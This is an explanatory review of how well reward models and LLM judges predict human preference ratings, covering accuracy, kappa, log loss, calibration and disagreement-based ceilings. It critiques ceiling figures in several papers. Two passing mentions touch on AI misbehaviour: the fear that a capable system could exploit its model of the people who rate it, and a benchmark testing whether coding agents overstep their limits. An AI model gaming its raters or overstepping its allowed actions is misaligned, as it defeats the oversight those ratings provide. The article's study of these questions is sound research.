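# How well AI models predict human preference judgments: the evidence and its limits

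## What it means to predict a human rating, and how the prediction is scored

In AI research, predicting human preference judgments means forecasting which of two answers to a prompt a person will call better. Companies that build language models pay people, known as raters, to make these comparisons, then use the judgments to train and rank models. Collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, so developers also build models to predict them. A reward model can score any answer, and learns from past comparisons to give the preferred answer a higher score. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, without special training for the task.

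Predicting human ratings matters for more than cost. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, hope that a good enough predictor of human judgment could be the target for training. Others fear what a capable system will do once it can model the people who rate it. Both groups have reason to ask whether the problem is nearly solved, and the answer depends on what counts as predicting a rating.

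MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 comparisons, includes the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair to illustrate disagreement about length. Suppose three of five raters prefer the long answer and two prefer the short one.

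If the target is the majority vote of the pool, the group whose votes the researchers combine into one label, a predictor that picks the long answer is correct. The target might instead be the next vote, cast by an unnamed rater from the same population. If the five votes reflect that population, picking the long answer is right 60% of the time, and no predictor that sees only the text could do better. If the target is the split itself, the predictor has to output a number, the share of votes for the long answer, which is 0.6.

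Researchers sometimes separate these targets explicitly. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a public competition on learning from disagreement, had entrants predict the distribution of labels on each item in one task and the label given by a specific rater in another. More often the target is mentioned only in the methods section, although it greatly affects the headline number. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, two people agreed 56% of the time, while an LLM judge matched the human majority 72% of the time. A majority vote is more stable than one person's vote, so the 16-point gap doesn't measure how much better the judge is than a person. A fairer test in the same paper removes one person from the pool and compares both that person and the judge with those who remain. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of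 these comparisons, with ties counted in its favour.

A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend heavily on which human judgments it is compared with. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) held the texts and model outputs fixed and found that using the majority of human coders as the reference, instead of single coders, raised measured agreement by 0.08 on average, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect.

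### How developers collect and use the verdicts

Most preference labels are collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Companies usually buy the preference data from vendors. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract at around $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks.

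Rating forms vary. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers, said which they preferred or declared a tie, and marked the winner as significantly or only slightly better. For HelpSteer2, another public collection, three to five raters per item scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues then inferred a preference from the difference in scores. Cohere's report on its model, *Command A* (2025), describes a form that combines both methods. Raters see the answers in shuffled order, score each from 1 to 5, may mark common failures, and then choose among five options from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. Developers commonly reduce all these kinds of ratings to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training.

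The standard reward model turns scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of about 0.4 gives 60%, and a gap of about 3 gives 95%. The 60% prediction would suit the necklace question. Training adjusts the scores so that the model assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

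For ranking models, developers need only the totals. Cohere computes a win rate against a fixed competitor, with each tie worth half a win:

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{ties}+\text{losses}}.$$

### Ties and grading scales

A model's measured accuracy depends on how researchers score ties, and there are at least three defensible ways to do it. Suppose raters call 20 of 100 comparisons a tie, and a reward model, which almost never gives two answers exactly equal scores, picks the human favourite in 64 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 80% if the researchers exclude the ties, 74% if they give half credit for each, and 64% if they count each as a miss.

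The number of ties depends partly on how raters are asked. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), 19.5% of pairs tied when raters scored each message separately from 1 to 5, and 8.5% tied when raters were asked directly which message was better. Agreement between raters was higher with direct comparison, at 57.3% compared with 44.2%. Raters also use the same scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied judgments of aesthetic quality, found that the extreme scores 1 and 5 made up 10% of one rater's ratings and 81% of another's, so a one-point gap cannot mean the same thing from both raters. Direct comparison reduced the differences between raters, but their share of ties still ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

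Forced choices also create a problem, because a rater who finds both options reasonable must still pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial models as judges of whether comments were toxic. The judge that ranked best under the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for raters who saw more than one acceptable verdict.

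One response to weak verdicts is to drop them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the paper tested models only on the "much better" ones. This test is cleaner but probably easier, so a score on it is little evidence of accuracy across all the comparisons participants saw.

When the target is the split in votes, researchers again tend to count a tie as half a vote for each side. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this, so three votes for A, one for B and one tie give A a share of 0.7. Under this rule, A's share is 0.5 both when all five raters call a tie and when half of a pool prefers A and half prefers B.

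### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Held-out accuracy is the usual score for a reward model. The developer keeps some comparisons out of training and counts how often the model picks the answer that the human label picks:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i],$$

where $y_i$ is the human label on item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's pick, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. On two-way comparisons in random order, guessing earns 50%.

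Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the predictor was, or whether the raters were unanimous. Zhang and colleagues scored several reward models on held-out MultiPref items, against every individual vote. A standard Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels reached 66.3%, and a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score reached 66.4%. The two models looked equivalent on accuracy, but they differed in how well they identified the comparisons on which raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed item above a randomly chosen agreed one. Chance is 0.5. The standard model scored 0.458 and the variance model 0.615, which is still modest. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, raises a broader worry. He calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers care about the language model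 that comes out of training.

Raw agreement uses the same count with a second rater's verdict in place of the label, so neither side has the status of truth. Its weakness is that two raters can agree often by luck when most items deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each verdict,

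$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose two graders each mark 200 items "pass" or "fail". Each passes 165 of them (82.5%), and they agree on 170 (85%). If they had handed out the same proportions of passes and fails at random, they would both have passed $0.825\times0.825=68.1\%$ of the items and both have failed $0.175\times0.175=3.1\%$. Chance agreement is therefore about 71%, and

$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.711}{1-0.711}\approx0.48.$$

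The graders' agreement was a little under halfway from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement. They agreed less about failures than about passes. Both passed 150 items, but of the 35 items that one grader failed, the other failed only 20.

With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50% and the same 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. Preference comparisons in shuffled order are usually close to this balance, apart from ties. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert votes, and warned that 85% agreement there amounts to a kappa of about 0.48. The match with the graders' numbers is a coincidence. The paper found a gap of 34 to 41 points between agreement and kappa. A good part of it probably comes from the treatment of ties, because the agreement figure leaves out the items that humans called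 ties, while kappa appears to include them. The paper attributes the gap to the balance of the labels, but balance lowers chance agreement, which raises kappa. With three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was about 10 points.

Kappa is also hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict occurs, because it can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters checked 200 pairs of test items; one accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5%, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, a single LLM judge had a kappa of 0.85 with humans on one type of violation and slightly below zero on two rare types, despite high raw agreement.

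### Correlation, log loss and calibration

When raters give scores instead of choices, researchers often report Pearson's correlation between the human scores $x_i$ and the predicted scores $y_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Spearman's version applies the formula to ranks. Subtracting a constant from every predicted score leaves both correlations unchanged, so a judge can score every item too low by the same amount and still correlate perfectly with the human ratings. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a judge that scores 0.3 points too low throughout, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45. The offset doesn't affect the order of models, but it can change who passes, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, adds the average size of the error and a kappa for pass/fail decisions.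 Rankings can also match despite substantial disagreement on single items, as they did for the two pools compared in *Whose Gold?* (2026).

Log loss scores the predictor's stated probability. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to answer A, and $y_i$ is 1 when the rater chose A and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right].$$

Lower log loss is better, and always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.69. Bradley-Terry training also minimises log loss. The example below compares the scores of two predictors that both favour the long answer on the necklace question, where the vote was 3 to 2.

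| Score on the necklace question | Predictor says 60% | Predictor says 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the five votes | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy against the majority label | 100% | 100% |
| Log loss against the five votes | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Log loss against the majority label | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The confident predictor does much worse than a coin flip when scored against individual votes but easily beats it when scored against the majority label, so a developer who trains on majority labels is rewarding overconfidence about the pool of raters. Log loss also has a drawback, which is that the same value can be excellent on one dataset and poor on another, because the best achievable value is 0.67 on this item and 0 on a unanimous one.

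Calibration asks whether stated probabilities match frequencies. Among all the comparisons where the predictor says 60%, raters should choose the favoured answer 60% of the time. The usual summary sorts predictions into $B$ bins and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b\right|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ items with mean prediction $\bar{p}_b$ and observed frequency $\bar{y}_b$. A predictor that says 50% about everything is perfectly calibrated on shuffled pairs and of no use to anyone. There is also a subtler gap. Imagine ten comparisons with a prediction of 60%, where the pool unanimously backs the favoured answer in six and unanimously rejects it in four. The predictor is calibrated on single votes, yet it is wrong about the split every time.

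Detecting that error requires several votes on the same item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of raters who prefer an answer as its target, so it can use only data with at least two independent votes per response. Such data are scarce. *Whose Gold?* had to exclude PRISM, a well-known preference collection, because no two participants rated the same item. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons with up to three individual votes each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts. Even with ten votes, the estimate of a true share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15.

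## How disagreement among raters limits the attainable score

On the necklace question, a predictor that sees only the text can match a random rater's vote at most 60% of the time. Other comparisons are less evenly split and allow a higher score. The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average of these limits, and a reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without it. Developers rarely know the ceiling, because most comparisons have only a few votes. They often know how frequently two raters agree, which is related to the ceiling but can differ from it by more than ten percentage points.

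### What agreement implies about the ceiling

Let $p_i$ be the share of the pool that prefers answer A on item $i$. The best guess is whichever answer most of the pool prefers, and it matches a randomly chosen rater with probability $\max(p_i,1-p_i)$. The ceiling $c$ is the mean over all $N$ items:

$$c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i).$$

Two random raters agree when both choose A or both choose B, so their average agreement is

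$$a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\right].$$

The rate at which two randomly chosen raters agree can never exceed the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. One rater's vote can serve as a prediction of another's, and the best predictor must do at least as well as this method. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two responses, and $m$ is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, then the best predictor matches a random rater with probability $m$. Two raters agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2\le m\cdot m+(1-m)\cdot m=m$.

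There is also a limit on how far the ceiling can lie above agreement. On a single item with agreement $a_i$, $2a_i-1=(2m_i-1)^2$, which rearranges to $m_i=(1+\sqrt{2a_i-1})/2$. Because the square-root curve bends downwards, the mean of several square roots is at most the square root of their mean. Together the two results give

$$a\;\le\;c\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If two raters agree 73% of the time, the ceiling on a model's accuracy could be anywhere from 73% to about 84%. It is 73% if the pool of raters is unanimous on 46% of the comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, and about 84% if every comparison splits the pool 84 to 16. A reward model with 73% held-out accuracy would be at the ceiling on the first dataset and about 11 points below it on the second, and a developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which dataset they have.

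Real datasets probably fall between these extremes. If 90% of the pool prefers A on half the items and 60% prefers A on the other half, two raters agree on 82% of the first half ($0.81+0.01$) and 52% of the second ($0.36+0.16$), or 67% overall. The ceiling is 75%, the average of 90% and 60%.

A model that matches a random rater 67% of the time on this dataset agrees with raters as often as they agree with each other, but its remaining disagreements may not all be noise. It could get that score by picking the pool's favourite on all of the 60–40 items but missing it on one in five of the 90–10 items, where raters nearly all agree. At 72%, the model would exceed the human agreement rate and still have room to improve. That wouldn't make it a better judge than the raters, since each rater was choosing the answer they liked, not predicting what others would choose.

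The highest attainable score depends on the predictor's inputs, and may be higher if they include information about the rater. It also depends on the pool of raters and the rating form, so a limit measured on crowdworkers doesn't apply to doctors judging the same answers.

### Majority labels raise the ceiling

A majority is more stable than a single vote, so scoring a model against majority labels raises the highest score it can attain. The table uses the same dataset, in which raters split 90–10 on half the comparisons and 60–40 on the other half, with votes drawn at random from the pool of raters.

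| Votes behind each label | Best possible predictor | One additional rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 81% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 71% |
| 25 | 92% | 73% |
| The whole pool | 100% | 75% |

As more raters vote on each item, the highest attainable score against the majority vote approaches 100%, even though two raters still agree only 67% of the time. On the items that split raters 60–40 in favor of A, most of a large panel will almost always choose A, so a predictor that picks A is almost always marked correct.

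The additional rater improves much less, because they keep voting for their own preference. The gap between that rater and the best predictor grows from 8 points with one vote to 25 points with the whole pool, so "better than a human rater" is a fairly easy standard for a model to meet on majority labels. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed 56% of the time. If the form allowed no ties, the formula above limits accuracy on a single vote to at most about 67%, so the judge could not have matched single votes at the 72% rate it reached against the majority.

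The 75% appears twice in the table, with different meanings. One is the highest score any predictor can achieve on one person's vote. The other is the average score one person achieves against the true majority of the pool, which a predictor can exceed.

### How a few votes can inflate the estimate

Nobody observes $p_i$ directly, so researchers estimate it from three or five votes. The simplest estimate is the observed share, which treats a 3–2 vote as $p=0.6$ and a 5–0 vote as $p=1$. This overestimates the ceiling, because chance makes small panels look more united than the pool is.

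*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of professional designers' preferences between posters, logos and other graphics from four image models. Two groups of five designers covered nine criteria between them, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion and six pairs of images per prompt. The paper gives 0.741 as the ceiling for a model that predicts the panel's majority, and calls this a leave-one-out figure, meaning the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four.

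The paper calculates the number as $\max(\text{votes})/5$, the larger side's share of all five votes. This isn't leave-one-out, because each designer's own vote helps determine the majority it is compared with. In a real leave-one-out test on a 3–2 pair, removing one of the three majority designers leaves a 2–2 tie, which scores half a point, and removing one of the two minority designers leaves a 3–1 majority against them, which scores zero. The average across the five designers is 0.3, while the paper's formula gives 0.6.

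Five raters who toss fair coins make a good check, since nobody can predict them more than half the time.

| Split of five votes | Frequency with coin tosses | Frequency in TASTE | Larger side's share | One rater against the other four | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6.25% | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 31.25% | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
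| Average with coin tosses | | | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average in TASTE | | | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The paper's formula gives raters who choose at random a "ceiling" of 0.69. A true leave-one-out calculation gives them 0.50, as it should, and gives the designers about 0.60. The paper also wrongly lists 0.625 as the average for random raters. That is the probability of a 3–2 split, and the distribution in the paper's appendix gives an average of 0.6875. The designers' margin over random raters under the paper's formula is therefore 0.05, not 0.12. The margin is still real. Zhu and colleagues compared the full distribution of splits and rankings with what random raters would produce, and found a clear difference on every criterion.

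The paper's second ceiling is 0.767. It assumes that a predictor gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the 3–2 pairs:

$$0.173+0.361+0.5\times0.466=0.767.$$

The sum is correct, but the reasoning has the same flaw. Some of the 4–1 votes arose by chance on pairs that divide designers evenly, and no model could reliably predict which way those votes would go. The formula also gives 0.69 for coin tosses.

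The correction changes how the paper's model results compare with a single designer. Nine existing systems, including six general models prompted as judges, matched the designers' majority between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time. A small model trained on the new data reached 61.1%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as about 13 points below a single designer, but it is roughly level with the leave-one-out figure of 60%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the designer, who is scored against the other four votes while the model is scored against all five. If the designers' votes are independent draws from one pool, the split frequencies imply that a sixth designer would match the five-vote majority about 61 or 62% of the time, which is still level with the model.

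The same frequencies give a rough range for the real ceiling. With five votes per item, they determine the averages of $(2p-1)^2$ and $(2p-1)^4$, here about 0.15 and 0.05. Those averages are compatible with a ceiling of roughly 63 to 69% for predicting one designer's vote and 70 to 81% for predicting a five-vote majority. So the paper's two figures may be roughly right as ceilings on the majority, but its formulas couldn't have established that. The model matched a designer's accuracy but was still some 9 to 20 points below the best possible predictor. It was right on only 65% of the pairs where all five designers agreed.

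Smaller panels inflate the estimated ceiling more. If raters voted by coin toss, the larger side would get an average of 75% of the votes with three raters, 69% with five, 62% with ten and 54% with a hundred. A dataset with three votes per comparison could therefore show a ceiling of 75% even if its labels contained no information.

### Splitting the raters into two groups

One remedy is to use separate votes to make the prediction and to test it. With five raters, the majority vote of three can be used to predict the votes of the other two. Raters who vote at random then score 50% on average, which is the correct score for chance.

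Splitting the raters has the opposite bias and usually underestimates the true ceiling, because the majority of three raters sometimes prefers the pool's less popular answer. On the 90–10 and 60–40 dataset, where the true ceiling is 75%, the majority of three matches another rater 70% of the time, while the larger side's share of five votes averages 80%. The method also assumes that both groups come from the same population and vote independently. If the first three raters were engineers and the other two were teachers, the score would partly measure how much engineers and teachers differ.

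Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applied this kind of split to emotion labels. The paper works with the lowest possible error, which is one minus the ceiling, and relates it to Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. If $H$ is the uncertainty in bits about a random rater's label for a given text, $K$ is the number of labels and $e$ is the predictor's error, then

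$$H\le h(e)+e\log_2(K-1),\qquad h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

The minimum error increases with the uncertainty of the label. With two labels, the second term disappears and the inequality reduces to $e\ge\min(p,1-p)$, which is the ceiling derived above, stated as an error. Fano's inequality therefore adds nothing for two-way comparisons once $p$ is known. With more labels, it gives a looser bound than the exact formula, so Inoshita relies mainly on the exact formula. Estimating $p$ is the harder problem in both cases.

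The main test uses GoEmotions, a collection of texts with about 3.4 raters each. After grouping the labels into seven categories, Inoshita compared several estimates of the lowest possible error for a predictor of one rater's label. The raw vote shares gave 25.8%, while a Bayesian method designed for small samples gave 39.1%. A public classifier had an error of 38.8%, so it could improve by 13 points under the first estimate but not at all under the second.

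Inoshita estimated the ceiling from one group of raters and scored the classifier on the other, so that no vote was used for both. This leaves very few votes in each group when a text has only three, so the paper reports a range of estimates. The most cautious one also removes some disagreement as noise. For that estimate, Inoshita assumes that each rater sometimes gives a label unrelated to the text and otherwise gives one drawn from the pool's real spread of opinion.

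Estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimate has gone wrong or that test labels have leaked into training. After varying the settings further, Inoshita claims only that at least about a third of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable.

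Deciding what counts as noise matters just as much with two labels, the case closest to preference comparisons. For irony, with close to five raters per text, the raw votes implied a ceiling of about 74 to 79%. The noise model attributed about a quarter of the irony labels to noise, and removing the estimated noise raised the ceiling to 86% on the most cautious estimate. If some of those votes came from people who sincerely read the text differently, 86% is too high a ceiling for predicting the next rater's label. Vote counts alone are little help in telling sincere disagreement from noise.

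### Correcting for rater error

Another remedy assumes that every comparison has a correct answer and that raters sometimes miss it. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to judge an automatic scorer of travel plans. Three travel experts judged each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries, choosing one itinerary, the other, or neither. Two experts agreed 71.7% of the time.

The model assumes that each expert gives the correct verdict with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the wrong verdicts at random. With $K$ possible verdicts, two experts agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake:

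$$a=r^2+\frac{(1-r)^2}{K-1},\qquad r=\frac{1+\sqrt{(K-1)(Ka-1)}}{K}.$$

For $K=3$ and $a=0.717$, this gives a reliability of 83.9%. The paper then applies the same reasoning to the scorer, which matched the experts 60.3% of the time. If its probability of being correct is $q$, its expected match with one expert is

$$qr+\frac{(1-q)(1-r)}{K-1}.$$

Setting this equal to 60.3% gives $q=68.9\%$. Qu and colleagues conclude that the scorer achieves about 82% of human reliability.

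The correction makes the strong assumption that every pair is equally hard. With two verdicts, the formula for $r$ becomes $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$, which is exactly the upper bound on the ceiling, and the version for three verdicts is also an upper bound. So 83.9% is the highest ceiling on a single vote that the experts' agreement allows. The true ceiling could be as low as 71.7% if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others. The correction also assumes that all experts are equally reliable and that their mistakes are independent. When two experts want different things from a holiday, the "correct" choice can only be the more popular one.

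As a check, the paper compares its model's prediction that all three experts should agree on about 59% of pairs with the observed share, 59.0%. This match supports the model less than it seems to, because the pairwise agreement rate almost determines the share of unanimous pairs. With three raters and 71.7% pairwise agreement, that share must equal 57.5% plus half the share of pairs on which all three differ, so the observed 59.0% shows only that all three experts differed on about 3% of pairs. A very different dataset would produce the same figures if the pool of experts were unanimous on about 48% of pairs, evenly split between two verdicts on 39%, and evenly split among three verdicts on 13%. The ceiling for that dataset would be about 71.7%, not 83.9%.

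The scorer's 60.3% is also the wrong input for the formula, which requires the scorer's match with individual experts. The paper measured its match with majority votes, on pairs where one route won a majority. Under the paper's own assumptions, a majority of three is right about 96% of the time, so there is much less label error to correct. Redoing the calculation lowers the corrected figure from 68.9% to roughly 61 or 62%, which is at most about 74% of a single expert's reliability, rather than 82%. The raw 60.3% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 53 to 67%.

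### Where the 60 to 70% figure comes from

Discussions of reward models often repeat that accuracy on older preference datasets has a ceiling of 60 to 70%. One prominent source is *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024), which introduced RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs with checked winners. In it, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues write that the older test sets are "known to have ceilings on accuracy between 60 and 70%" because raters disagree. They cite a single paper for the claim and give as examples Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers and OpenAI's data on summaries.

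*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement among annotators at "about 0.6 to 0.7" and gives two figures from earlier work: about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's training labellers. Neither figure is a ceiling on the score a model can reach, and Wang and colleagues don't present them as such. The RewardBench paper seems to have turned the range into a ceiling when it cited it.

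The 72.6% figure is also outside the stated range, and it comes from OpenAI's work on following instructions, not from the summaries. If it is how often two labellers from the same pool agree when choosing between two answers, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting one labeller's choice is between 73% and 84%.

Anthropic's 63% measures agreement between two different groups, researchers and crowdworkers, so it constrains the attainable score even less. A predictor that copied the researchers would match a crowdworker 63% of the time, so the ceiling for predicting crowdworkers is at least 63%. The figure sets no upper limit, because the crowdworkers might agree perfectly with one another and still differ from the researchers on 37% of comparisons.

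To find bad labels, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and averaged the models' scores for each pair. On about a quarter of the training comparisons, the average favoured the answer that the human had rejected. GPT-4's judgments matched the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs where the average most strongly favoured the human's choice, and on 16.4% of the 500 where it most strongly favoured the rejected answer. Reversing the labels on the most doubtful fifth of the training data improved accuracy on a validation set cleaned with GPT-4.

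This is good evidence that the doubtful labels differ systematically from the rest, but it doesn't show the highest score a model could reach on the original data. A single vote from a rater in a 20% minority looks the same as a mistake, and only more votes on the same comparison could distinguish them. Cleaning the test labels with GPT-4 also changes what the score measures, because a model then gets credit for agreeing with GPT-4 where the human rater disagreed.

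RewardBench's results raise some doubt about a 70% limit. The best reward model on four older test sets averaged 75.3%. This doesn't refute the claim outright, because the average includes two sets besides the Anthropic and OpenAI data that Lambert and colleagues named. If the model had scored exactly 70% on both of those, it would have needed to average about 81% on the other two.

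## Why raters disagree with one another and with themselves

The two raters who preferred the short answer about necklaces may have had different reasons. One may dislike long lists, while the other may have clicked the wrong button or might have chosen differently the day before. The ceiling calculation treats these votes alike because a predictor given only the text can't predict any of them. A predictor with more information could predict some of them, so the room for improvement depends on why raters disagree.

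*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a classification of disagreement in language data, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. The table applies that distinction to four sources of disagreement about AI answers.

| Source | Would the rater repeat the vote? | Information that could help predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | Often not | Almost none. A very fast response may flag a doubtful vote, but not the rater's real preference |
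| Unstable preferences | Not reliably | The circumstances, such as wording, the order of the answers and what the rater saw before |
| Stable differences of taste or values | Usually | The rater's past votes or stated preferences |
| Several correct ratings | Depends on how the rater picks among them | The text, for the fact that several ratings fit; the rater's habits, for which one they pick |

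Telling these sources apart usually takes repeated questions or comparisons between groups of raters, and few preference datasets allow either.

### Slips and inattention

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because an answer pair was incomplete, or because the rater failed an attention check or behaved abnormally in some other way. Not all of these were careless votes, and some careless votes surely got through, so 16% is only a rough guide to how common they are.

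Some ratings are implausible enough to suggest a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a participant in the PRISM collection who scored the same answer 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The answer only repeated the user's own words, so the participant probably hadn't read it when they gave it a 47.

Statistical estimates of rater reliability are hard to interpret. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports an average reliability of 0.646 for MultiPref's raters and values between 0.479 and 0.699 for HelpSteer2's. The lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belong to people who labelled very few items. These estimates usually depend on how closely a rater's votes match everyone else's, so a careful rater with unusual taste can get the same low score as a careless one.

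Random clicking has a limited effect on consistency unless it is very common. If raters with otherwise fixed preferences click at random on 10% of two-way comparisons, they make the same choice about 90% of the time when shown the same pair again.

### How often raters repeat their own choices

In the available studies, raters who judge the same comparison twice make the same choice well below 90% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants saw questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared an answer that drew on their personal details with one that didn't. In the test mentioned earlier, some of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their first choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 (68%).

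Raters with fixed preferences would have to click at random on 40% of the pairs to be only 68% consistent with themselves, which seems too much for inattention alone. Some mismatches may be mild, however, because a rater who called the pair a tie the second time also counts as inconsistent. If we ignore ties, the formula for the ceiling also applies to one person's repeated votes. With 68% self-consistency, the ceiling on predicting that person's next vote is between 68% and 80%, even with complete knowledge of their lasting tastes.

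The sample is small. The 95% interval for the overall repeat rate is roughly 57 to 79%, even before accounting for the data coming from only ten people. Participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. It is plausible that people repeat strong preferences more often, but with 46 and 29 pairs, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence for the decision to test models only on the strong preferences.

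In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three people tried to predict the ratings that participants had given in conversations with chatbots. One of the three happened to have been the participant in one of those conversations. Weeks later, this person matched 60% of their own pairwise choices, compared with an average of 64% in the other six conversations. On the yes-or-no ratings, they matched 80.5% of their own, compared with 73.4% for the others. Neither gap means much with one person and one conversation, but this person was far from reproducing their own ratings.

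The best evidence comparing disagreement within and between raters comes from older language tasks. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 texts in each of four tasks, and labeled them again two weeks later. Two raters agreed 66.7% of the time, and one rater agreed with their earlier self 74.2% of the time. The most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%.

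Those two averages allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose there are two labels, and a given rater has probability $p$ of choosing the first one for a given text. If $d_b$ is how often two raters disagree and $d_w$ is how often one rater disagrees with their earlier self, then

$$d_b-d_w=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where the variance is across raters, averaged over texts. If every rater had the same $p$, people would disagree with themselves as often as with each other. The share of disagreement due to stable differences is therefore $1-d_w/d_b$, and the same logic works with three labels.

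| Task | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with themselves | Share of disagreement from stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

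On these tasks, a predictor with perfect information about each rater's habits could account for about a quarter of the disagreement. The rest would remain even with complete information about the rater. The share it could account for is largest for the question about logic, which is surprising because one would expect personal values to matter most for offensiveness and sentiment.

I would not carry the 23% over to preferences between AI answers, though.

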